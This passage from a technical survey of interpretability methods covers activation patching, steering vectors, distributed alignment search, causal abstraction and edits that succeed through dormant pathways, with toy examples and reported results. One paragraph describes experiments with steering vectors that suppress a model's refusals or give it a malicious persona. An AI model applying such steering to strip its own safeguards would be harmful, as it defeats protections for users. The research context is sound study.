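| B, input 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, input 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of class A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both edits change the answer to A, as the researcher hoped. But on input 1, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs, so the flip is no evidence of how the network recognises class A.

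Grant and colleagues conclude that the edit crosses the decision boundary only through the dormant pathway. Their figures show this for input 1 but not for input 2, where the score comes from unit 1, which a natural class-A input also activates. As confirmation, they report that moving the edited vector to the nearest mixture of class-A vectors removes the flip. But for both inputs that mixture is the class-A average, which the network doesn't assign to class A either (last row), so moving the vector there would undo the flip whichever unit had caused it. The example does show that an average of natural activations can behave unlike any of them, which is also a problem for mean ablation.

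For both inputs, the experiment is evidence that adding this vector makes the network answer A, but not that the network reaches the answer as it does on natural class-A inputs. A developer who only wants to change the answer may need only the first claim, but someone explaining the unedited network needs the second.

### A change that waits for another context

Grant and colleagues then added a final layer that chooses between three classes and also receives a number c from the context:

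- score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + ½ × unit 3
- score for B = 0.25
- score for C = unit 3 + c − 1

The network outputs the class with the highest score and breaks ties in favor of the earlier letter. For the edited version of class-B input 1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5, so the network outputs A if c is at most 0.75 and C if c is higher. Unit 3 is zero on natural inputs, so the network can output C for them only if c is above 1.25.

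If the researcher runs all her tests with c at 0.5, she sees the answer she expected. With c at 1, the same edit makes the network answer C, which none of the four natural inputs would produce in that context. Nobody can test an edit in every context. Grant and colleagues recommend repeating edits in different contexts and reporting any divergence outside the directions that later layers ignore.

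They also propose a rough test for harmful divergence. The researcher finds the natural activations nearest to the edited one and the directions in which they vary. She takes the part of the edited vector that those directions can't account for and adds it to many natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, she counts the divergence as harmless. Both edited vectors in the table fail this test, including the one that uses no silent unit. The test can miss a change that appears only in contexts she didn't try.

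### Steered states match no prompt

The most general result concerns steering, which here means adding a fixed vector to the activations at every token position. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked whether any prompt could produce the same activation as steering. A function is surjective if it reaches every point in its target space, and the function here maps prompts to activations.

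A steered activation almost surely equals no natural activation. This has been proved for steering vectors drawn at random and, under mild assumptions about the prompts used, for vectors computed in the usual way, as a difference between two average activations. Even if someone deliberately chooses a vector so that the steered activation at one position matches a natural one, the activations at the next position almost surely differ.

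In their proof, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered and a natural activation as a function of the model's weights. For the transformers they consider, this function is real-analytic, which means that around every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They therefore need only one setting of the weights that makes the distance nonzero, and they construct one for each case. "Almost surely" refers to the random weights at the start of training. For trained models, they rely on earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that different prompts almost surely give different activations and that training preserves this.

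This result is weaker than it may sound, because an exact mismatch is nearly guaranteed for any edit that can take real values. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so all possible prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The activations they produce are therefore also countable, and a countable set of points has no volume in a continuous space. Adding a randomly chosen vector will produce an activation that matches none of them, even if the vector is a billion times shorter than a normal steering vector and later layers ignore it completely. The theorem therefore applies equally to a tiny, harmless edit and to one that activates a dormant pathway. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones, which matters more for interpreting an edit.

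The proof also assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. If an activation has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, there are 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible vectors, which is fewer than the number of possible 2,000-token prompts with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Counting therefore no longer rules out that some prompt matches a given steered state, though it doesn't show that one does. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover rounding, though they found similar results in a model they had compressed to 4-bit precision.

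### Looking for the nearest prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They used two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each. At each position, they tried every token in the vocabulary to find one that produced the target activation. This search recovered the original prompts from natural activations but found no match for steered activations, even at the first token, for any model or prompt.

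They then took the nearest token at each position anyway. In most cases this recovered the original prompt exactly, even when the steering was strong, and the model answered that prompt as it would without steering. So a steered activation looks like the original prompt's activation with something added, rather than the activation of another prompt. The search covered only prompts of the same length as the original.

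One experiment used longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of the model complying with similar requests before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct became more willing to comply, as it does under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. This suggests that the prompts and the steering changed its behaviour in different ways. However, the examples also change much else in the activations, so the total distance can't show whether the part that controls refusal moved closer to its steered state.

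The theorem rules out a prompt that reproduces the steered state, but the comparison also shows that a prompt may still produce the same kind of output from a different state.

### Borrowing values from real inputs

Resample ablation keeps an edit realistic by replacing a component's activation with one that the component produced on another input. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for this method. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its activation carries no information relevant to the task. They rarely mean that any number could replace the activation, since a huge one would break the model. Substituting an activation from a random input tests the claim directly, because that activation keeps all its usual properties except its connection to the current input.

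This keeps each borrowed activation in its natural range, but the rest of the network still runs on another input, so the combination may be unnatural. Causal scrubbing makes such combinations part of the test. The researcher states which parts of the network she thinks compute what, and this hypothesis determines which activations can replace each other. If she thinks a component detects whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, its activation on (8, 0, 4) should be able to replace its activation on (5, 6, 7). If she thinks another component doesn't matter, its activation can come from any input. The method makes every replacement the hypothesis allows, throughout the network at once, and measures how much of the performance remains. If performance drops, the network depended on some relationship that the hypothesis left out.

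The result of patching can depend on which activations come from the same run. In the example where h₁ and h₂ cancel, patching h₂ alone gave a misleading flip. Causal scrubbing uses the same random input for everything that is unimportant to a given step under the hypothesis. It would take h₁ and h₂ from the same run, so they would still cancel, and the correct hypothesis that only h₃ and h₄ matter would pass.

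Redwood Research used the method to test three claims about how a small transformer checks whether brackets balance. Testing the first and second claims together preserved 88 per cent of the network's performance, testing the first and third preserved 84 per cent, and testing all three preserved 72 per cent. The researchers took this to mean that their hypothesis was subtly wrong. But the full test mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in one run, so some of the loss may reflect the network's response to combinations that no ordinary input produces. One of the researchers later said they were quite confused about how to interpret such numbers.

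Mixing inputs can also make a hypothesis look better than it is. Suppose that two activations are always equal, and are 1 or −1 equally often. Their sum has a variance of 4, but taking them from separate inputs reduces the variance to 2. If that variation normally interferes with later layers, the mixed network may perform better because there is less of it.

### Fitting a constant that does little damage

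Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. *Deletion* removes information about the input. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one, or respond in a way they never did in training because the false information conflicts with the rest. Researchers measuring a component's importance usually want to measure only the effect of deletion.

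This is why they searched for the least damaging constant, a method they call optimal ablation:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with a inserted, original output)

Here L measures how far the two outputs differ. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws, and that average can't be lower than the minimum. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage from zeros, averages or random activations to spoofing.

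By this measure, borrowing natural values doesn't solve the problem. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, replacing the median component's activation with the best constant (optimal ablation) did only 17.7 per cent as much damage as replacing it with a randomly borrowed activation. Unnatural states may not explain all of this difference, because later layers may simply treat the sentence as a different normal sentence. Optimal ablation also ranked components more similarly to replacement with activations from matched sentences (rank correlation 0.907) than zeros, averages or random activations did.

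However, the definition does not require the constant to stay within the component's natural range. The search usually starts from the component's average and moves in whatever direction reduces the damage. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps of this search. It also scores each constant by how well the edited model predicts the tokens in the dataset, not by how closely it matches the original model, so a constant that corrected the model's mistakes would also score well. A constant could in principle do little damage because it activates a dormant pathway that helps with the task. Li and Janson concede less than this, saying that some spoofing may remain because every possible value may convey at least weak information.

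### Training edits to resemble natural activations

For DAS, Grant and colleagues tried adding a penalty for unnatural results, the *counterfactual latent loss*. After a swap, the researcher knows what value each variable of her program should now have. She can therefore collect natural activations from inputs with those values and average them to get a target. If ĥ is the edited activation and t is the target, then

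loss = ½ × (distance between ĥ and t)² − ½ × (cosine similarity of ĥ and t)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. In the Llama-based model, a small weight on this penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing how often the network gave the predicted answer. Grant and colleagues had to generate extra inputs to compute the penalty, because the dataset rarely contained an input with the right combination of values. If no input can have that combination, the average that the penalty needs can't be computed.

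They also tested, on artificial data with ten classes, a version that applies the penalty only along the directions that carry the variables. The earth mover's distance along those directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the accuracy of the swaps stayed above 99 per cent. With this penalty, the learned coordinates also worked better on classes they had not been trained on. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. Some of those runs used the penalty and others didn't, so another effect of the penalty might explain part of this relationship.

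Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance does not guarantee that an edit avoids dormant pathways. In their three-unit network, for example, the edited vector that activates unit 3 is 0.5 away from the class-A average, while the two natural class-A vectors are each about 0.71 away. A penalty based on distance from the average would therefore be lower for the edited vector than for either natural one. Checking which units are active would reveal the problem, because unit 3 is zero on every natural input and 0.5 in the edited run. Grant and colleagues suggest this kind of check as a practical safeguard.

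## Edits that give the right answer through the wrong pathway

In most of the experiments so far, the researcher chose the edit in advance, such as replacing one head's output with its average. Researchers can also have a computer search many possible edits for one that produces the answer they predicted. Such a search can reveal structure that no ready-made edit would, but it can also find an edit that produces the right answer through a dormant pathway, which the unedited network doesn't use.

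### Swapping one variable of a program

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network works like a human-readable program. The researcher writes a program with named variables and hypothesizes which activations carry each one. She then checks whether changing a variable in the program has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

For IOI, the program could have a single variable that records whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening pair. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the repeated name comes second, so the program outputs the first name, Mary. If someone sets the variable to "first" and changes nothing else, the program outputs the second name, John.

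An *interchange intervention* makes the corresponding change in the network:

1. Take the sentence above as the base. As the source, choose a sentence whose repeated name comes first, such as "Paul and Anna went to the park; Paul gave a book to".
2. Run the network on the source and save the activation that is supposed to carry the variable.
3. Run the network on the base and insert the saved activation.
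4. Compare the network's answer with the program's, which here is "John".

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the percentage of tested pairs on which the two answers agree. An IIA of 100 per cent means the program correctly predicts the network's answer for every swap the researcher tried.

### Searching for the direction

A variable like this may occupy a single direction in a large activation vector, and nobody knows in advance which one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for it. For one direction v of length 1, the edit is

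patched activation = base + (source · v − base · v) × v

The dot products measure how far each activation lies along v. The edit moves the base activation to the source's position along v and leaves the part at right angles to v unchanged. If a variable needs several dimensions, DAS instead learns a full linear change of coordinates, as in the experiments of Grant and colleagues, and swaps all the coordinates assigned to that variable.

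The search makes this edit on many training pairs, measures the probability the network gives to the program's answers, and adjusts v to raise that probability. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs the search did not use.

If she had instead chosen v beforehand, perhaps after studying what the later heads read, a high IIA would confirm a prediction that could easily have failed. After a search, a high IIA is less surprising, because the search selected v for producing those answers. Testing on new pairs guards against a v that fits only the training sentences, but not against one that works on every sentence by a route the unedited network never takes, because the search scores only the final answer.

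### Two directions that both copy the input

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a small network in which an edit gives the right answer through the wrong pathway. The network takes a number x and computes three hidden units, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x.

The third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit also holds the input, but no later part of the network uses it, so it is *disconnected*. The second unit is *dormant* because it is zero on every input, though it would affect the output if it were active.

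Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The program "output the input" predicts that a successful swap will give 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the base's component along the direction is 1/√2 and the source's is 5/√2. The difference is 4/√2, and multiplying it by (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the base, (1, 0, 1), gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

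Patching the first or second unit alone does not change the output, but patching along their sum does. The first unit distinguishes the two inputs and the second can change the output, so a direction that combines them does both. For any base x and source x′, patching along this direction gives the state ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output x′. The IIA is therefore 100 per cent for both this direction and the third unit, so a search that scores only the output gives them the same score.

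(The successful patch of the third unit also creates a state that no input produces, since the first and third units are always equal on ordinary inputs. The mismatch is harmless there because nothing reads the first unit.)

### A direction in an MLP that the task does not need

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10 read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

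This MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space, or three quarters, are therefore disconnected, meaning that the output matrix maps any change along them to zero. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the name's position, one in the MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates.

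They also computed the gradient of the name movers' attention, which is the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts their attention from one name to the other. This did not require searching for an edit that works.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Searched direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
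| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Searched direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

Figures above 100 per cent mean that the model came to prefer the other name on average. Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the original answer, yet swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the disconnected part of that direction, which can't affect anything by itself, eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the comparable test. It was also similar to the gradient direction (cosine similarity 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions), so here the search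 result was consistent with evidence from the later heads.

A search even found a direction in the MLP with a stronger effect after the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices. A randomly weighted MLP hasn't learned to represent the position of a name, so a successful search in an MLP doesn't by itself show that training put that information there.

They expect such directions in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal, so some direction in its activations will distinguish the two cases. Its output matrix can write in nearly any direction of the residual stream, so another direction in its activations will affect the component that reads the signal. An edit along the sum of these two directions works whether or not the MLP takes part in the task.

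### Changing a fact where the model may not store it

The second case was factual recall in GPT2-XL, a larger model of the same family. For pairs of facts, Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction in an MLP that would change the model's answer, for example by making it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They often succeeded, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Swapping the whole MLP activation also had a negligible effect.

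This result bears on ROME, a method for editing facts. ROME changes an MLP's output matrix by adding the product of a column vector and a row vector. Hase and colleagues had found that ROME can change a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, a ROME edit is close to an edit of the activations along one direction. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new fact, with 1 meaning the model became certain of it. Without the disconnected part of the direction, every score was below 0.001.

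A successful ROME edit does change the fact, but it is not evidence that the layer had stored it.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Some of the researchers who developed DAS rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, say that these directions are simply facts about how networks represent things. (The two camps were on good terms. Makelov and colleagues thank Atticus Geiger, one of the reply's authors, for helping to write parts of their paper.)

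Their main argument is geometric. Ordinary inputs move a layer's activations through only part of the space, and that part can include disconnected directions. In the toy network, ordinary inputs move the activations along (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected first unit. A direction that faithfully represents a variable may therefore have a disconnected component too.

Wu and colleagues also claim that testing a direction by removing its disconnected part would reject the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the correct answer. The second and third units can cancel in the output, so even the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

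But that figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. As Wu and colleagues note, Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. The patched state is then (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the test does not reject the third unit. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, but it doesn't in this example. However, the rescaled test doesn't reject (1, 1, 0)/√2 either. The toy network has only one output, so only one direction affects it, and removing the disconnected part turns both candidates into that direction. We therefore can't tell from the toy network whether the test is any good. The test could and did give different results in GPT-2, whose MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

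The reply's other objections concern the experiments:

- **The edit mostly failed.** The direction in the MLP changed the answer in about 4 per cent of cases, in a model that gets 91.6 per cent of sentences right. Wu and colleagues take this as a failure to find the variable. In their own earlier work on a model called Alpaca, IIA was around 85 per cent.
- **The main measure can mislead.** If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the logit difference is gone, but the answer is the same and the model was almost undecided to begin with.
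- **Some of the evidence is correlational.** Makelov and colleagues compared how well the disconnected and connected parts of the direction separate the two kinds of sentence. Wu and colleagues object that activations can track a concept closely and still have little effect on the output.
- **The factual searches used one pair of facts each.** Each search trained and tested its direction on the same pair. The matching program is just "return the source's answer", and many directions could fit that without working for any other fact.

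The last objection is strong for the factual experiment, which did not use new pairs. It doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which did use new sentences. The objection about the measure is correct in general but weaker in this case. Removing 46.7 per cent of the average logit difference would cut the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that several components often contribute to the same task, so that three edits of this size would together change the answer. A researcher who scored components by logit difference, as is common, could well have concluded that this MLP carries the position.

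Wu and colleagues repeated the search at several places in GPT-2 small and largely agreed about where the position is. They reached an IIA of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP's activations. Layer 8's attention output reached about 48 per cent, although each of its heads alone reached only about 0. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 reduced the accuracy most, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' account of the S-inhibition heads. So both groups think the attention heads supply the position and the MLP does not, but they disagree about what to call a direction in the MLP that changes the answer anyway.

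### Two ways to read x − x + x

The toy network's output is 2h₂ + h₃. One can write the same sum as

output = (h₁ + h₂) + (h₂ − h₁) + h₃

On an ordinary input the three terms are x, −x and x. In this description, the network makes two positive copies of its input and a negative copy that cancels one of them. When x is 1, the supposedly illusory patch replaces the first term with 5, giving 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, and each term has a clear role. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one correct description. They accept that causal abstraction can't determine which description matches the network's true structure and can show only that the tested swaps don't distinguish them.

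Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their labels in the toy network are artificial, that they have no general definition of the "true" explanation, and that the MLP in GPT-2 could contain two meaningful signals that cancel. They think such signals are unlikely for three reasons. Strong signals should rarely cancel almost exactly. The directions exist even with random weights. And their argument implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction, although earlier studies found that most MLPs play no significant part in a given task. Rewriting GPT-2 the way one can rewrite the toy network would also mean mixing the MLP's activations with the residual stream, and they argue that these should count as separate parts.

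These reasons favour the view that the MLP is uninvolved, but they depend partly on judgments about which explanations are simpler and which parts of a network are natural units. The two descriptions imply the same activations and output on ordinary inputs, so we can't tell which is right by observing the unedited network. Makelov and colleagues' practical advice is less controversial. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where all the information passing through a position must be, and checking the result by some means other than its effect on the answer. Swapping the whole component, as they did, is an easy check.

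### Maps flexible enough to fit any program

DAS normally uses a linear map between activations and variables, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the task, some map matches the two perfectly. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs give different activations (input-injectivity) and that the layers after the edit can produce every possible answer from some activation (output-surjectivity).

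A small invented example shows how a flexible map can do this. A network receives two bits, a and b, stores them as its hidden state (a, b) and outputs a. It never uses b. A researcher proposes a different program:

- P = b
- Q = 1 if a and b differ, and 0 otherwise
- answer = 1 if P and Q differ, and 0 otherwise

This program gives the same answers as the network, but it computes them from b. The map from (a, b) to (P, Q) is reversible, so she can use it to run interchange interventions. Suppose the base is (0, 0), which maps to P = 0 and Q = 0, and the source is (0, 1), where P = 1. Swapping in the source's P gives P = 1 and Q = 0, so the program predicts 1. These values map back to the hidden state (1, 1), and the network does output 1.

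The same procedure works for every pair, so the IIA is 100 per cent, but the network still does not use b. The swap succeeded because the map also changed a on the way back. A linear map can't do this, because the same change in P always moves a by the same amount. Here, when P goes from 0 to 1, a must rise if the base is (0, 0) and fall if the base is (1, 0).

Sutter and colleagues also tested nonlinear maps by repeating an earlier DAS experiment, in which a network sees two pairs of objects and reports whether the pairs have the same relation, equal or unequal. With the original linear maps, the network's first layer had been easier to match to the tested programs than later layers, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps. Nonlinear maps also reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent in networks with random weights.

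The IOI experiments used language models from the Pythia family. IIA reached 100 per cent with randomly initialised models, which cannot do the task. Nonlinear maps also matched the smallest trained Pythia models to the algorithm, although those models can't do the task either. These matches don't meet the formal definition, which requires the network and the algorithm to agree on unedited inputs. IIA measures only the answers after a swap, so it can be perfect even when the unedited model is wrong.

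One defence is to keep the maps linear. Sutter and colleagues say this avoids the problem with arbitrary algorithms, but the analysis then depends on the assumption that networks encode information linearly, and there is growing evidence that some information is encoded in other ways. If researchers drop the assumption, they have no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps don't solve everything either, since the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the toy network is linear.

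Another defence is to compare the trained network with an untrained one. Sutter and colleagues found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect IIA, so the complexity a map needs seems to reflect what the network has learned. A researcher could report how much better a map of fixed complexity does on the trained network than on random weights, much as selectivity compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. A map that computes the answer itself would do well on both networks and so show little improvement, but the researcher would still have to choose the complexity.

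### Planting pathways to get a known answer

It is hard to settle how often edits succeed for the wrong reason, because nobody knows the right reason in a real model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding dormant pathways to four existing language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

activation = max(0, u · z − b)

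where z is the input to an MLP after the edited layer and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the largest value that u · z takes on any of their test prompts. The unit is therefore zero on all these prompts and the models' decisions are unchanged, but an edit that pushes u · z past b switches it on.

Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time, in four versions. In the first, the planted units are new and write directly to the output. In the second and third, they drive one existing neuron or 64 of them. These three pathways are *visible*, because using them takes some individual units outside their range on ordinary prompts. In the fourth version, the planted units spread the signal over 128 neurons, and each neuron stays within its ordinary range. Liu and Chen call this pathway *in-range*, because only the combination of values is unnatural.

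The models had to choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", or "is" or "are" after prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet". Liu and Chen ran every edit twice, once with the planted pathway on and once with it off. If an edit gave the predicted answer only with the pathway on, they labelled it a *wrong-mechanism success*. The study covered about 1.4 million edits.

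### Distance from natural activations does not reveal the problem

Liu and Chen tested three measures of an activation's distance from natural ones, and two were poor at identifying wrong-mechanism successes by their greater distance. They tested distance because an edit that uses a dormant pathway might leave the activation unusually far from natural ones. One of the two measures uses the nearest natural activation, and the other uses the directions in which nearby natural activations vary. Their AUROC for separating wrong-mechanism successes from other successes was between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task in every model, and it never exceeded 0.62 on either task.

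Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be *closer* to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one. The same two distance measures were more useful for picking out, among all edits, those in which the planted pathway supplied most of the decision, with scores between 0.53 and 0.84. But that set includes failed edits, and a researcher would report only the successes as evidence.

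The third measure, Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. Its scores among successes were inconsistent, ranging from 0.28 to 0.82 depending on the model, task and kind of pathway. The rough test for harmful divergence that Grant and colleagues proposed was just as inconsistent, with scores from 0.23 to 0.87.

### Clamping what comes after the edit

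Liu and Chen's own test looks at the layers after the edit. For each MLP neuron in those layers, they record the range of values it takes on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. They then repeat the edit and force every neuron to stay within its range. The score is

hidden-pathway contribution = (lead of the chosen answer − its lead after clamping) / typical lead on ordinary prompts

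with negative results counted as zero. For example, if the edited model prefers "she" by 4 logits, clamping cuts this to 1 and the typical lead is 3, then the score is 1.

The toy network shows why this can work. Suppose its ordinary inputs run from 1 to 5. The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gave (3, 2, 1), but the second unit is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Clamping that unit to 0 gives (3, 0, 1), and the output falls from 5 back to 1. Patching the third unit gave (1, 0, 5). Each of these values is within its ordinary range, so clamping changes nothing and the output remains 5.

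For visible pathways, clamping distinguished wrong-mechanism successes from the rest in every model, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 1.00. This is partly by design, since the test removes the kind of activity these pathways produce. Liu and Chen treat the result as a sanity check.

In-range pathways are the harder test, and clamping largely failed on them. It scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 it scored 0.94 on "is" and "are" but only 0.54 on pronouns. The toy network also illustrates this failure if its state is described by h₁ + h₂, h₂ − h₁ and h₃, which ordinarily range from 1 to 5, −5 to −1 and 1 to 5. The patched state (3, 2, 1) becomes 5, −1 and 1, all within range, so clamping these three quantities would leave the output at 5. Whether the patch passes the test therefore depends on the coordinates used.

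Liu and Chen tried to detect unnatural combinations by first moving the later activations towards those of similar ordinary runs. On in-range pathways, this raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and to 0.85 for Qwen on "is" and "are". On pronouns, the scores were only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, no better than guessing.

### How often searches end up on a planted pathway

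Liu and Chen also ran DAS in the models with planted pathways. The table gives the percentage of DAS's successes in which the planted pathway supplied more than half of the chosen answer's lead. The ranges cover the three kinds of visible pathway.

| Model | Pronouns, visible | Pronouns, in-range | "Is"/"are", visible | "Is"/"are", in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 16.5 | 0.2–7 | 6.7 |
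| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 15.9 | 17–26 | 17.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 5.7 | 46–47 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 24.9 | 47–76 | 38.2 |

On pronouns, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes relied mainly on a visible planted pathway, although the models also had their own way of doing the task. For "is" and "are" in GPT-2 small, where Liu and Chen say the natural signal is strong, the search mostly used the model's own mechanism. So the result depends on which pathway is easier for the search to use. Liu and Chen had made the planted pathway easy to use, since pushing a unit one standard deviation past its threshold changed the logit difference by about 3. The percentages show what a search can do when such a pathway exists, not how common such pathways are.

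In GPT-2, Liu and Chen reduced the search's reliance on the planted pathway by adding a penalty for activity in later MLPs that differed from activity in ordinary runs with the predicted answer. On pronouns with visible pathways, the search's success rate fell from 94 to 98 per cent to 87 to 89 per cent, while the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted pathway fell from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent. The penalty did not solve the problem when the search was barred from the directions carrying the model's own signal. That search succeeded less often, and at least 92 per cent of its successes still used the visible pathways.

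### Unmodified models

Finally, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the same models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if it scored above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical lead. For ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, at most 0.8 per cent of successes were suspicious in any model or task.

Liu and Chen then barred the search from the direction DAS had already found and from one or more of the directions along which natural activations vary most. With one of those directions barred in Pythia-6.9B, the search still succeeded on 24 to 33 per cent of examples, depending on the task. None of these 2,232 successes was suspicious. They take this as consistent with Wu and colleagues' view, since the model's real signal may extend over more directions than they barred.

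The result was different in Qwen2.5-7B. On "is" and "are", 49 of 154 successes were suspicious with one of these directions barred and 47 of 155 with four barred, or about 30 per cent in both cases. On pronouns, 10 of 71 were suspicious with one barred and 8 of 69 with four. All the suspicious cases came from edits at the last token of the prompt, after layer 20. They involved neurons that are active on ordinary prompts but that the edit had pushed out of range, rather than normally silent units.

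In this setting, the search succeeded on only about 6 per cent of the examples for "is" and "are", so the suspicious cases are about 2 per cent of all attempts. Liu and Chen call them candidates because they can't confirm the cause without a planted pathway. Clamping may also set off self-repair in later layers, which would distort the score.

The low rates in the other models are similarly limited as evidence. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes that used a visible pathway, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used an in-range one. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that ran through attention heads or other positions. The results are therefore good evidence that standard edits on these tasks rarely depend on individual MLP neurons leaving their ordinary range, but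 almost no evidence about edits that depend on unusual combinations of ordinary values.

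## What steering shows about the direction that was added

Researchers who steer a model usually compute the direction from examples rather than search for an edit that produces the answer they predicted. The direction is typically a difference of averages, such as the average activation on flattering replies minus the average on frank ones. They multiply this vector by a chosen strength and add it to the model's activations. If the model then flatters more, they may conclude that the vector represents the concept of flattery that the network itself uses. This conclusion rests on four claims, and evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

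| Claim | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Adding the vector changes the behaviour | Steered and unsteered runs on prompts that played no part in making the vector |
| The effect is specific to this vector | Other vectors of the same length; unrelated tasks |
| The vector carries the named concept | The opposite sign; a range of doses; whether later steps use the edited value as the concept requires |
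| The network relies on the direction without the edit | Removal of the direction, compared with removal of random directions |

### Switching a model into Chinese

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports several of these tests for one small model, Qwen 3.5-2B. The direction separates English from Chinese, and the score is the share of the output in Chinese.

| Edit | Share of output in Chinese |
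|---|---|
| Steering from English towards Chinese, layer 18 | 0.994 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.027 |
| Steering from Chinese towards English, layer 18 | 0.001 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.866 |
| Chinese output, direction removed at early or middle layers | 0.890 (no change) |
| Chinese output, direction removed at the last layer | 0.176 |

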